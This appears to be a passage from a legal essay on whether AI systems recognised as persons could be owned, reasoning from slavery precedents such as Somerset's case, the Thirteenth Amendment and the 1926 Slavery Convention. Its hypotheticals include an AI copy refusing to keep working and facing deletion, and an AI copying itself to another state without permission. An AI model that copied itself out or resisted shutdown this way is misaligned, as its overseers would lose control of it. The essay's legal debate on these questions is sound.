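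The reply is that a custom of owning animals covers only animals. Courts have strictly interpreted authority to hold persons, so a general practice of owning machines would not be a settled custom of owning persons who run on them. The practice is also recent, since commercial computing began only in the 1950s. Even the century of slaveholding behind Steuart's claim was too short to count as immemorial custom.

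But the reply works only for someone who already accepts that the AI is a person. A judge who regards it as a thing will see no need for a special custom, just as no judge asked for one in Happy's case. So the absence of a law granting ownership of an AI person matters little until a court accepts that the AI is a person in the legal sense.

State laws that deny personhood to AI systems do not grant anyone ownership of those systems, and a strict reader would not infer such a grant. But these laws would let a judge in Idaho or Utah rule that an AI system is not a legal person and never reach the question of ownership.

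### A person who starts out as property

Somerset had been brought to England from America, so Mansfield could leave Steuart's title intact in Virginia and decline to enforce it in England. An AI person would come into being inside the country, on a machine and from files that the company already had rights to under local law. No border crossing would separate the AI from those rights, so the court would have to rule that something its own law had treated as property was no longer property.

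This difference is real, but it helps the company less than it seems to. Mansfield reasoned that a master needs authority from the law of the place where he uses his power, and that applies to holding someone who has never left home. Francis Hargrave had argued in Somerset's case that villeinage was the only hereditary bondage English law had ever recognized, and that it could not be created afresh. If English law let no one own a person who arrived from Virginia, it is hard to see how it would let anyone own a person created in Manchester.

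The company might answer that whoever owns a thing owns what comes from it, as the owner of a cow owns her calf without needing a statute. In early Virginia, this rule did not automatically extend to people. It applied to the children of enslaved women only when the Assembly enacted it in 1662, after Elizabeth Key had won her freedom through her father. A company that claimed to own a person who emerged from its servers and files would be relying on the same kind of rule without a statute to support it.

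An owner could also complain of losing his investment. The defendants in the Mississippi case of 1818 argued that a ban on slavery could not take away vested rights, and the court rejected this. The Fourteenth Amendment later settled the point for human slaves by voiding any claim against the government for "the loss or emancipation of any slave". It is unclear whether this would defeat a company's claim for compensation over an AI person, because the company would presumably deny that it had ever owned a slave.

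### The Thirteenth Amendment

The Thirteenth Amendment bans slavery and involuntary servitude in the United States, except as punishment for a crime, and it binds private owners as well as governments. The express-authority rule leaves a legislature free to create ownership of persons. But if the amendment covered AI persons, no legislation by Congress or a state could let anyone own one.

The text of the Thirteenth Amendment does not mention persons or humans, so an AI person's lawyer could say that it abolishes a condition, whoever is in it. In the Slaughter-House Cases (1873), the Supreme Court said that the amendment would also forbid the enslavement of Mexican or Chinese workers, although Congress had been thinking of Black slavery when it drafted the text. Solum similarly pointed out that the framers of the Fourteenth Amendment probably had no intentions about artificial intelligence,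 so the general principle behind their idea of a person is what counts.

The argument against applying the Thirteenth Amendment to AI persons is that "slavery" in legal texts in 1865 always meant the enslavement of human beings. In 2012 a federal court in San Diego dismissed a suit on behalf of five orcas at SeaWorld, holding that the amendment applies only to humans. DiFiore lists that case among those that denied legal personhood to animals.

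The SeaWorld ruling does not bind other courts, and an orca cannot tell a judge that it objects to its work. But the court reasoned from what slavery has meant historically, and that reasoning applies equally to machines. The horse example also shows that "slavery" has to mean the ownership of persons, not of just anything. So even a court that reads the amendment as a ban on a condition must decide who is a person, and judges today would probably say that only humans are.

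Congress could avoid that question by banning the ownership of AI persons. The law would have to define them, which would be hard. Under the Hubbard test, for example, a developer could dispute each of the three capacities.

### The Slavery Convention of 1926

Article 1 of the League of Nations' Slavery Convention defines slavery as "the status or condition of a person" over whom somebody exercises "any or all of the powers attaching to the right of ownership". The French text has "individu" for "person", so neither version uses the word "human". The Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948), which Hubbard quotes, is less open to covering AI persons, because its ban on holding anyone in slavery comes shortly after the statement that "all human beings are born free and equal".

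The delegates who negotiated the 1926 Slavery Convention were concerned with human slavery in Africa and Asia, and a court would be unlikely to find that they had agreed to anything about machines. Treaties can cover cases their drafters did not foresee, but states would have strong grounds to object if judges read the ordinary word "person" as creating an obligation towards a new kind of being.

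The definition is more useful on ownership, because it covers a "condition" as well as a "status" and so does not require legal title. In R v Tang (2008) the High Court of Australia applied an Australian offence based on this definition to a brothel owner who had bought Thai women and made them work off large debts. The court held that the offence covered people who were in fact treated as owned, even though nobody in Australia could legally own them. Any law protecting AI persons would need the same reach, because a company could lose legal title to an AI while keeping nearly all its power over it.

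The treaty would not prevent new legislation in Britain either. Parliament can pass an act that conflicts with a treaty, and the courts will apply it if its words are clear. A British act authorising people to own AI persons would therefore satisfy the express-authority rule, however objectionable it was.

### An AI person copied between two states

No court has decided a case like the following hypothetical. Suppose that State A treats every AI system as software, while State B has a statute that forbids owning an AI person. A company runs an AI person on a server in State A. To serve its customers faster, it copies the files, including the AI person's memories, to a server in State B and runs both copies. After a month, the copy in State B refuses to keep working, and the company decides to delete it.

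A court in State B should stop the company. Nothing in State B's law supports an owner's power over the copy, and the company chose to send it there, just as Mary Slater chose to take Med to Boston. Even the Dutch High Court, which sent Claas back to Curaçao, accepted that slaves who came to Amsterdam with their master's consent were free.

The copy in State A has never left that state. Human slaves could not be in two places at once, so no earlier court had to ask whether freeing someone in Boston also freed the same person in New Orleans. If the two copies are separate persons, the one in State A gains nothing from the other's freedom, just as Somerset's freedom did not free anyone still in Virginia. If they are one person, that person is free and owned at the same time, whereas Grace James was free in England and then a slave again when she returned to Antigua.

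A court can avoid this puzzle by following Mansfield and asking which law governs the place where the company uses its power over each copy. Each copy then has the protection of the state where it runs. This is workable, but the AI person might find it unsatisfactory if it regards both copies as itself.

Suppose the company copies the files from State B back to State A and switches off the server in State B before anyone goes to court. If the returning copy is the same person, courts would face the old disagreement over whether slavery reattaches on return. Lord Stowell would let State A treat the copy as property again, and the Paris court that freed Furcy would not. But the company could also argue that the copy in State A is a new system that has never been free anywhere, and if a court accepted that, the company would win under every rule.

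The narrow reading of Somerset's case, which forbids only forcible removal, would be almost useless to an AI person. A company could copy the AI's files to another state and later switch off the original. The copying would not carry anyone away, because the original would still be running, and switching it off would not move anyone either. The first state would have to forbid both the copying and the switching off.

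Finally, if the AI person in State A copied itself to State B without permission, two of the judges in Forbes v Cochrane would have protected it while it was under State B's law. The Dutch judge who called Claas both a thief and stolen goods would have thought the description fit even better here, because the AI would have copied its owner's trade secrets by copying itself.

If these are American states, the company would go to federal court. Copyright is federal law, there has been a federal trade secrets act since 2016, and State B cannot override either. A judge who finds copyright infringement may order the copies destroyed. Thomas Sims was in a similar position in 1851, when Massachusetts had no slavery but federal law supported his owner.

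The company's copyright in the code does not make it the owner of the AI person, but a court order to destroy every copy would have the same effect as an owner destroying the AI person. The judge would have discretion to refuse the order. In 2011 Congress barred patent claims that include a human organism. There is no comparable limit on copyright in the code that an AI person needs in order to exist.

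### Control without title

Somerset could leave Westminster Hall on foot and look for work, but if the highest court in the country held that nobody owned the AI person, it would still be on the company's computer. The company might hold the only copy of the AI person's weights, pay for the electricity and decide what connections the machine had to the outside world.

Solum reprints a passage from William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984) with the same joke. A character asks whether an AI owns itself and is told that it is a Swiss citizen, but that a company owns its basic software and the computer. The character compares this to owning someone's brain and knowledge while that person's thoughts "have Swiss citizenship".

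Ordinary law would give the AI person some help. The owner of a ship does not own the passengers and cannot throw them overboard when he no longer wants them. In Ploof v Putnam (1908), the Vermont Supreme Court held that a family caught in a storm could tie their boat to a stranger's dock, and that the dock's owner was liable for casting them off. By the same reasoning, a court might forbid a company to switch off a machine on which a person's life depends. But the family needed the dock only until the storm passed, while an AI person would need a computer for as long as it lived.

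The court could also order the company to hand over the weights, so that the AI person could run somewhere else. That would force the company to disclose a trade secret, and the rule in Somerset's case does not authorize it. The rule determines when a court should refuse an owner's claim, but it does not require the former owner to provide a house, wages or a way to leave. In 1785, for example, Mansfield's court held that Charlotte Howe's years of service in Captain Howe's household did not entitle her to poor relief.

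The university system in Hubbard's example tried to solve the problem by bargaining, offering most of its computing capacity in exchange for power and upkeep. It could bargain because it had spread through the internet and would have been very hard to shut down. An AI person on one server, which the company could switch off at any time, would have to accept whatever terms the company offered. It might end up in a position much like the one Van Cleve calls near slavery, working indefinitely without pay for someone who no longer claimed to own it.

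A company might not need the server to control an AI. Solum imagined a controller with a red button marked "Obey" that made an AI unable to disobey whoever held it. He argued that the possibility of such a device would not show that AI systems lack free will, because humans with a similar implant in their brains would still be persons, though they would have lost an important capacity. A law that only abolished title to AI persons would let the company keep such a controller.

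Legislators would therefore have to deal with hardware, secrecy and the means of control as well as ownership. Parliament faced a similar problem in 1833. Its act ended the ownership of people in most of the colonies, but made most freed adults keep working without pay for their former owners, as "apprentices", for up to six years. Protests brought the arrangement to an early end in 1838.
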